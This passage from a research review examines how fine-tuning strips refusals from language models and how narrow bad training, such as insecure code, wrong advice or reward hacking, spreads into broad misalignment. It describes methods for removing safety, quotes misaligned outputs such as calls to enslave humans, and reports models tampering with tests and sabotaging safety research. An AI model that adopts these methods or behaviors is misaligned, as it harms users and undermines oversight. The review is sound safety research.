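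To test whether the opening words were responsible, Qi, Panda and colleagues penalized changes to the model's predictions during fine-tuning, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. With this penalty, training on 100 harmful examples produced a harmfulness rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and training on the obedient-identity examples produced 8.1% instead of 79.5%. A model trained to summarize conversations learned the task almost as well as without the penalty, and its harmfulness rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%. This is strong evidence that much of the increase in harmfulness comes from changes to the opening words.

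*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of a standard safety training method fades after the opening of a response, and that introducing the training in stages roughly triples the total effect. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including closed Gemini and GPT models, by fine-tuning them on harmless data alone. They suggest that refusal may depend heavily on memorized wording.

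Teaching a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer is not enough to make its refusals durable. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When the trained model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued the answer only 2.8% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove its refusals.

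Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 for programmers on harmful code and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 100 of these, the model still had at least a 60% chance of opening with a refusal. In 74 of those 100 cases, it opened with a refusal and then produced harmful content. The base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, did so at most 16% of the time. The models and tests differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, if fine-tuning had only worn away a thin layer of safety, the model should follow through on a refusal about as often as a base model does. It seems to have also learned to comply after declining.

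### A direction for refusal

The other well-known explanation concerns the model's internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the average activity on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones to get a direction in that space. They did this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

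Erasing the part of the activity that lay along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, erasing the direction cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1%, and fine-tuning on 243 harmful examples lowered it about as far. In the largest model from each of the five families, erasing the direction changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points, but slightly lowered scores on a test of common misconceptions.

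If one direction controls refusal, a very small change to the weights can turn refusal off, and a handful of examples could plausibly be enough to find that change. Arditi and colleagues also found that the direction exists before safety training. In the four base models they checked, harmful requests produced activity along it and harmless ones did not. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to something the model had learned in pretraining. They say they don't know what the direction represents, and that it may represent harm or danger more than refusal.

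Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for lack of ability or information, and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them has much the same effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. On that account, a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

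After harmful fine-tuning, models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they rarely refuse. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which brought refusals close to zero. Before this training, they had fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models, the classifiers scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tian and colleagues fitted new classifiers to three models trained on 300 harmful examples. The classifiers scored above 97% on the same measure in the later layers, although the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test.

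The classifiers are weaker evidence than they may appear. Lee and colleagues found that counting words alone separated their two sets of requests with 83% to 85% accuracy, and that classifiers did almost as well on base models (91% to 94%) as on chat models (95% to 98%). So the ability to recognize harm comes mostly from pretraining. Fine-tuning leaves that ability largely in place but disconnects it from refusal.

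### Defenses that follow from these explanations

If refusal is located in one part of the network, a developer might protect it by preventing that part from changing. To test this, Lee and colleagues copied the original model's activity into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time and found the depth from which refusals came back. They then froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the harmful training.

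Freezing the layers protected Llama's refusals against ten harmful examples, but they had collapsed by 25. At 100 examples, refusals were close to zero in all six models. The depth at which the original activity restored refusals had also moved, from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28 in Llama, so training had broken refusal in the unfrozen layers. Freezing the layers that explain how a model refuses therefore does not necessarily protect its refusals.

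Freezing layers may still help when a customer's training data contains harmful examples by accident. When 5% of the data was harmful, Llama with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% was harmful, it refused 8% to 14%.

Other developers try to build resistance into the model before they release it. Hossain and colleagues tested seven such methods on three models and found that most made almost no difference against a well-tuned attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a method called TAR lowered the average StrongREJECT score under attack from 0.85 to 0.79. A version of that model that TAR's developers released resisted somewhat better, but it scored 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Results were better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against that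 attack, a carefully tuned method called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07.

Defenses are more promising when a company runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, because it can then change the training objective. Tian and colleagues' defense, SafeHold, keeps the model's prediction for the first token close to the original model's and trains it on complete refusals to a fixed set of eight requests. This lowered the average rate of harmful compliance by 72 percentage points, and the model wrongly refused only 2.7% of harmless requests. Combining the two parts worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test, which again suggests that the opening words are important but don't fully determine whether a model refuses.

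Researchers now test new defenses against fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, as in *RefusalGuard* (2026). But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it without the defense. For open models, none of the methods that Hossain and colleagues tried withstood a determined attack. Providers of closed models have more control, but Guo and colleagues' results show that it has not always been enough.

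### Whether the Assistant has changed

Neither explanation requires a persona, since the Assistant could lose the habit or the link and otherwise stay the same. After removing the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-3 8B Instruct, Arditi and colleagues looked for signs of a wider change. The edited model's answers to harmless requests were nearly indistinguishable from the original's and often identical. When asked which of five requests it would refuse, it named the same three as before, though its reasons no longer made sense. A model that had taken on a different character would probably have described itself differently. This evidence consists of a few sample answers from one model, and fine-tuning might change more than removing a direction does.

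Some of the Assistant's caution may also outlast its refusals. In the experiments with frozen layers, 30% of the answers to harmful requests counted as safe without being explicit refusals, compared with 7% after unrestricted training. Two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning.

The breadth of the change is better evidence for a persona. Tian and colleagues found that harmful examples on general subjects weakened a model's refusals to write malicious code more than harmful examples about code did. A character who complies with everything would behave this way, but so would a model with one mechanism for refusing all kinds of requests.

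*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model's internal assessment of harm is much clearer at the markers that open the Assistant's turn than in the words of the answer. Inserting those markers again partway through a harmful answer makes the assessment clearer. This links the assessment more specifically to the Assistant's role, as the persona selection model might predict. But post-training always places refusals directly after those markers, so a simple habit of refusing would probably be tied to them too.

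The penalty on the first five tokens doesn't settle the matter either. It almost eliminated the effect of the obedient identity, which seems to favor the explanation based on opening words. But persona switching could also explain the result, if keeping the model from producing the persona's first words keeps the persona from appearing at all.

Testing traits unrelated to refusal would give better evidence of whether ten harmful examples bring out a different character. If they do, the model's tastes, opinions and manner should change along with its willingness to comply. The helpful-only version of GPT-4o lost its refusals without becoming generally malicious, which suggests that these other traits don't have to change. Qi and colleagues sent their fine-tuned models only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether anything else about the Assistant changed.

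## Experiments in which narrow bad behavior spreads to the whole character

To find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character, researchers have to ask it harmless questions on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, because harmful requests show only whether the model complies. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, models that had learned one narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes answered these harmless questions with violent advice, illegal schemes or talk of enslaving humanity.

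### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to produce code with security vulnerabilities. The users in these tasks wanted ordinary programming help, and the assistant never warned them that the code was unsafe. In an example that Li and colleagues reproduce, a program is supposed to fetch data only from a company's own web addresses. The assistant's code checks only how an address begins, so an attacker can get past the check by adding text after the company's name.

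The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for instance, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. (On the larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.)

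The insecure-code dataset contains 6,000 examples. When Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, reused it, they went through it once in batches of four, which makes 1,500 updates of the weights. Llama-2 had needed only ten examples and five updates to comply with half of the harmful requests it received. The insecure code is tiny compared with the pretraining data, but this experiment alone does not show that a whole disposition can change as quickly as the habit of refusing.

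Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these did not become broadly misaligned. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the prompts also seem to differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, puts the overlap between the secure and insecure prompts at less than 5%, although Dubiński and colleagues describe the secure answers as responses to the same requests.

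A more informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a computer security course. Models trained this way showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the answers were the same, learning to write insecure code cannot by itself have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code.

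The theory of stored characters predicts this result, but a theory of shallow safety habits does not. Li and colleagues' similarity account can explain part of it, because requests that mention a class differ more from the ordinary test questions. Some evidence supports that explanation. When Dubiński and colleagues added a similar classroom note to the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o hardly ever did.

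### Requesting the bad behavior in advance

Inoculation prompting turns this control into a training method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short system prompt to the training examples to request the unwanted trait. They then fine-tune the model as usual and test it without the prompt.

The first tests of the method used harmless traits. After training on math problems with answers written in capitalized Spanish, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on other subjects. When the training examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

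To counter emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This sharply reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code or on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a drop from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so they had learned the narrow behavior but little of the broader misalignment.

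The prompt has to describe the behavior. A system prompt protected against broad misalignment when it described the model's code as often containing a subtle error, but a nearly identical prompt that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not. Tan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could work through an association they had trained into the model. They taught a small Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. A name can therefore change what the model learns from the same answers if the model already connects the name with the trait.

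Tan and colleagues explain the method in terms of surprise. Fine-tuning minimizes −log p of the target answer, which is already small if the prompt has made the answer likely, so there is less pressure to change the weights in a way that affects every conversation. Another explanation is in terms of characters: the prompt makes the bad answer likely even from an obedient Assistant, so the answer is no longer evidence of malice. Both explanations predict that a relevant prompt will help and an irrelevant one will not, but the first does not refer to characters.

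A third dataset used by Tan and colleagues is harder to interpret. It pairs questions about art, music and literature with unusual answers, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers are harmless, yet training on them produced some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The prompt about a malicious assistant reduced the effect here too, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that the model perceives malicious intent in the answers. That interpretation seems strained, since enjoying bad recorder music is odd but not malicious. People who show off such tastes online may often be trying to provoke others, but nobody would have predicted this dataset's effect from the persona account.

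*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes the requests for educational code among its controls, but neither that control nor inoculation removes all the effects of the bad training. Tan and colleagues were surprised that a test-time system prompt of "You write secure code" could still bring out misalignment in models inoculated during training on insecure code. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post that replicates and extends seven of the original setups, argues that a model may simply tie what it learns to the added prompt. The behavior would then fade without the prompt, whatever the prompt implies about intentions.

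Two of Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the protection doesn't come only from the model tying its bad behavior to the training prompt. The model could have tied its behavior to irrelevant prompts too, but those gave no protection. And removing the prompt eliminated the malice, but the model still wrote insecure code. Still, a model may more easily tie bad behavior to a prompt about bad behavior, so this probably explains some of the effect. Anthropic also reports on its alignment blog that more passes through the data sometimes weaken the protection, and that how strongly a prompt elicits a behavior only roughly predicts how well it will inoculate against it.

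### Bad advice in other domains

Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* collects 49 datasets from the literature, in 19 domains including sports, mathematics and political opinions. Earlier studies had reported emergent misalignment from 41 of these datasets.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made the most systematic early comparison. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each question, the model also wrote a correct answer, an obviously incorrect one and a subtly incorrect one. The obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly incorrect ones contained more technical detail.

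All the incorrect datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Bad advice produced more misalignment than insecure code did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way they generated the data. Another possible reason is that many of the test questions are also requests for advice. Li and colleagues found that the advice datasets they examined were close to each other in the model's representations and generally far from insecure code.

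Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. It might instead mean that a plausible lie suggests a worse character than a ridiculous one.

The resulting models misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtle errors were less likely than those trained on obvious ones to recommend illegal acts. These differences fit better with fine-tuning selecting among several bad characters, or mixing them, than with it always switching the Assistant to the same stored one. They also fit a simpler explanation, that what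 spreads most is whatever resembles the training data.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on their helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which already had a misalignment score of 7% before any bad training. About half of its bad answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a life problem, and most of the rest were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data as much as tripled the score, but the bad answers stayed mostly within these areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made the model misaligned across the questions, about as badly as the ordinary GPT-4o. So a model can lose its refusals, and even get worse in the areas where it already behaved badly, without becoming generally malicious. Safety training did not protect the ordinary GPT-4o from becoming malicious.

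### Smaller models and human-written data

Model size also matters, though studies differ on how much. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences and compared versions trained on insecure and secure code. When asked what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

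Only two of the 12 models, both with over 200 billion weights, became consistently misaligned in two runs with different random seeds. Three others did so in one run. Larger models were more susceptible (correlation of 0.67), and models that started better aligned deteriorated more.

Training on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment in much smaller models. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect in the simplest possible setting. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a model with only 14 billion weights gave up to 40% misaligned answers while staying 99% coherent. Turner and colleagues also tried models with as few as half a billion weights, and found that a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix could be enough to produce the effect. The threshold of 200 billion weights therefore seems to apply to insecure code and to Schreiber and Goldstein's test, not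 to emergent misalignment in general. Turner and colleagues' medical dataset was again large, with 7,049 examples according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

Most of the advice in these experiments came from language models instructed to be wrong, which makes it unusual text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by using answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers are hardly evidence of a malicious author, so the misalignment they produced needs another explanation.

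Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several human-written datasets, both good and bad. The resulting models gave some misaligned answers, but they also gave incoherent ones. When the researchers required incoherence to stay below 5%, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. Minimally rewriting the human answers in GPT-4o's own words reduced both misalignment and incoherence. The researchers suspect that training on text very unlike the model's own output disrupts the model in a general way, and they think this is probably a different effect from the one that bad advice produces.

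### How many examples it takes

Researchers chose to use about 6,000 examples in the original datasets, but the effect can appear with fewer. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* found that models trained on 1,247 harmful medical examples also gave harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on Wang and colleagues' bad career advice and tested it on 44 questions. After training on all 5,900 examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples, or about 18 updates of 16 examples each) produced a slightly higher rate. A few hundred examples can therefore change how a model answers questions unrelated to the training topic, although the rate of misaligned answers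 was highest on questions about safety and harm, which most resemble requests for advice.

A single pass through 1% of the data, or 59 examples, was not enough. But that pass made only four updates, and the standard run took ten just to raise the learning rate to its full value. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the most influential 1% to match the number of updates in the full run, it recovered most of the effect, while the least influential 1% produced almost none. So a few dozen well-chosen examples can be enough, but to find them, the researchers first had to train a model on the whole dataset and estimate how much each example contributed to its bad answers.

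The choice of examples made a large difference. One selection of 5% of the data led to as much as 60% misaligned answers, and another to only 20%. The most influential examples included advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential included a recommendation that an engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginner's course. An honest but poorly informed adviser might easily give the second answer but probably wouldn't give the first. The more influential example is therefore stronger evidence of a bad character, as the persona account requires.

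Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing data by such qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by estimated influence. Which examples were influential also differed between models. For career and education advice, the rankings from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, whereas repeated runs of one model gave rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If influence depended mainly on what a reader of ordinary text would infer about the author, rankings from models trained on similar text should be more alike.

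Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models while training them on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant broad misalignment up to the eighth update, after about 1,000 examples, and then deteriorated sharply. By then it had already learned at least 93% of the task of writing insecure code. The average across all runs that ended in misalignment was also 93%.

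The models seem to have learned to write insecure code first and changed more broadly afterward. The mixture-of-characters account predicts a delay followed by a sudden change, but if the malicious character were the source of the insecure code, the code and the malice should appear together. The observed order is closer to what gradient descent should do to a mixture in which the malicious character starts out very rare, since training would at first mostly change how the Assistant itself answers.

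Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early. They could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, however, misalignment kept rising as the model fitted the bad data more closely, and none of the learning-rate schedules they tried substantially reduced misalignment without worsening the fit. The findings are compatible if most of the useful learning comes early, but a developer who wants the last few percent of performance will probably have to accept some of the misalignment.

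### Mixing good examples with bad

Real training sets are more likely to contain some bad examples than only bad ones, so Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75% insecure answers. The internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona already became more active at 5% bad answers.

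Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o, with more reassuring results. Wrong financial, health and legal advice caused noticeable moral misalignment only when it made up over 75% of the data, and mixtures of good and bad code had no effect. The paper is hard to rely on, because these results contradict its discussion section, where they report that misaligned answers rose tenfold with just 10% to 25% incorrect data.

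Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful chat answers instead of secure code. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

| Study | Bad examples | Good examples | When misalignment appeared in standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Mild at 25% bad |
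| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild at 75% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial, health or legal advice | Correct advice in the same field | Above 75% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Incorrect code | Correct code | Not at any mixture, up to 90% bad |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful chat answers | Below 0.4% at every mixture, up to 90% bad |

The strict Bayesian picture makes a definite prediction here. Suppose a share f of the examples is bad, each bad example gives b bits of evidence for the malicious character M, and each good one gives g bits for the Assistant. M gains ground on average if

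$$f\,b-(1-f)\,g>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f>\frac{g}{b+g}$$

A threshold near 25% for health advice would mean that one bad answer outweighs about three good ones. A threshold near 75% for code would mean that three insecure programs outweigh one secure program. These ratios could make sense, because honest programmers often write insecure code by accident, while honest advisers seldom give dangerous medical advice.

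The calculation also predicts too abrupt a change. With 6,000 examples, an average gain of only 0.1 bits per example would put M 600 bits ahead, so the Assistant should vanish as soon as the share of bad data passes the threshold. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment instead. A malicious character might hide its nature most of the time, which would lower the rate of misaligned answers, or each further example might add less evidence than the one before.

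Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the good chat examples also keep the bad behavior out of ordinary conversation without erasing what the model learned from the insecure code. When a system prompt imitated the format of the coding tasks, the GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time.

### Rewards instead of examples

All the experiments so far trained the model to imitate complete bad answers. Those answers came from a language model instructed to be wrong, so they might have carried traces of that instruction and conveyed the malice themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model produced its own answers about health, law, car maintenance or code, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones.

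Rewarding inaccurate answers also led to broad misalignment in many of the domains, while rewarding accurate answers did not. Training eventually made the models incoherent too, so Wang and colleagues tested the latest version of each that gave less than 5% incoherent answers. A reward is a single number and contains no description of malice, so they conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

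With reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Safety training had made no such difference when the models learned from example answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, which makes sense because a model without safety training shows more bad behavior for the rewards to reinforce.

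The reasoning of these models provides more direct evidence about characters. The original o3-mini's reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, the models' reasoning sometimes named a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy persona", AntiGPT or DAN. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character that users had invented to get chatbots to break their rules. The model must have learned that name before this training, because a reward cannot teach it.

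The models' mentions of such characters are what we would expect if training had made an existing character more likely. We would not expect them if the cause were shallow safety habits or similarity between prompts. But the mentions don't establish that the persona caused the bad answers. They appeared only some of the time, and a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces its answer. They might also be a consequence of the change rather than its mechanism.

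### Cheating on programming tests

Although developers rarely choose to reward bad advice, they can easily reward cheating by accident. In reward hacking, a model finds a flaw in the grading and earns the reward without doing the task, for example by altering the tests its program is supposed to pass.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic released on November 21, 2025. They gave a pretrained model information on how to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments used in developing Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, scores on all the misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. Marks and colleagues say the model sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

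This training was extensive, so it isn't evidence that a few examples can change a model's character. The result matters because the bad behavior arose in realistic training and because the effect again depended on what the model had permission to do. When the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat, it still learned to cheat but no longer became broadly malicious. Strict instructions seem to have had the opposite effect, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. This is what we would expect under the persona account, because someone who cheats despite an explicit ban is probably less trustworthy than someone who cheats with permission.

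Golechha, Black and Bloom found a weaker effect when they repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In one version, the system prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts describing the same tricks. Most of the models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment varied from run to run.

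The bad behavior also varied between tests. In the second version, one run of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model gave a bad response 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but only 2.5% of the time on Betley and colleagues' questions. In two of the four models, training on the synthetic documents about cheating raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, so the documents may have had an effect of their own. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this increase in their model.

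Wang and colleagues also found a limited effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of tampering with programming tests, and examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning. Both models had misalignment scores of 0% on the main questions. But compared with models that had not learned to cheat, they were more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and to answer confidently when a question required a tool they did not have.

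If these models switched characters, the new character looks more like a dishonest worker than a villain who wants to rule the world. Such a worker fakes test results, blames a colleague and claims to have done work that never happened. But these behaviors belong to the situations most similar to the training tasks, so the similarity account would predict much the same pattern.

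## Experiments that restore good behavior with little data

Fine-tuning can also make a misaligned model behave well again. Researchers call this re-alignment, and judged by the usual tests, it takes much less data than the bad training did. If the bad training switched the Assistant to another character, re-alignment might simply switch it back. But some re-aligned models that pass the usual tests still act maliciously when a prompt resembles the bad training data, so re-alignment may remove less of the bad behavior than those tests indicate.

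### Re-alignment with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on either secure code or correct health advice, in batches of four examples, and repeated their 44 test questions along the way.

| Updates | Good examples seen | Misalignment rate, secure code | Misalignment rate, health advice |
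|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Forty secure programs removed about three quarters of the misalignment, and the 0.1% left at the end came from a single ambiguous answer. The paper is inconsistent about the amount of data. Its text equates 35 updates with 120 samples, although 35 batches of four make 140. A summary table lists 200 samples, and the abstract gives a few hundred. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives 30 updates, or 120 examples, which matches the curve.

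The health result is the more interesting one for persona switching because it suggests that good examples repair more than the topics they cover. Training on about a hundred correct health answers almost eliminated malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code, even though the health answers had nothing to do with programming. One of them, for example, tells someone with frequent nosebleeds to try a saline spray and consult a doctor.

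Li and colleagues' similarity account can explain part of the result. Health is the largest category in the test, with about 23% of the questions, and many of the other questions also ask for advice. The account explains the effect of the secure code less well, since that code looks less like the test questions but worked slightly better. A defender of the account could reply that secure code directly reverses what the insecure code had changed.

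### What the good examples left behind

The 44 questions make the repair look somewhat more complete than it was. Wang and colleagues also used 179 prompts covering more kinds of bad behavior. Every kind became rarer during re-alignment, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 updates, or 720 examples. The model re-aligned with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the same domain as the bad training reverse it more effectively, while those from another domain mainly suppress its spread to other subjects.

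This result is hard to explain with the simplest version of persona switching. If a malicious character had been writing the insecure code, bringing back the Assistant should have brought back secure code too. Other experiments have also separated insecure code from malice. Models trained with an inoculation prompt kept writing insecure code without the malice, and DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to write it before becoming malicious. The Assistant itself probably learned to write insecure code, and the broader malice was a further change that good examples of almost any kind could undo.

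Alternatively, the extra training may simply make a model forget the bad training. *Emergent misalignment and realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, describes a short student project that misaligned a Llama base model and then possibly re-aligned it by fine-tuning it on positive data. A commenter objected that general text unrelated to AI might have had the same effect, in which case the model need not have learned anything about being good. The objection also applies to the GPT-4o experiment, since both sets of examples showed a competent assistant giving correct answers. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. Uniform forgetting should have weakened both the malice and the coding habit, but the health advice removed most of the malice and left more of the coding habit.

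Some evidence suggests that a re-aligned model's view of itself recovers along with its behavior. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own harmfulness and found that the ratings rose after the bad fine-tuning and fell after re-alignment. A change of character would have this effect. By contrast, the Llama model that stopped refusing requests when Arditi and colleagues removed one direction still described itself much as before.

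The network also seems to keep whatever produces the Assistant's good behavior. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies several features that had become less active in misaligned models. Making these features more active through steering could re-align the models without any new examples. But many of the features that worked best did little to misalign the original model when they were suppressed. Losing the helpful features therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce a malicious character.

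### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A re-aligned model may behave well only because the test questions don't look like its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this hidden problem conditional misalignment. They looked for it after three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the question about a bored user put them on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o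 on a test of common misconceptions, on which ordinary misaligned models do worse.

For the insecure code, the cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text. The test questions stayed the same. The table gives the rates for each remedy.

| Remedy | Model | Cue | Rate without cue | Rate with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous recipes, 80% harmless | GPT-4o | Sea or fishing in the question | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
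| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Python format | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | Various system prompts | Little or none | Up to 31% |

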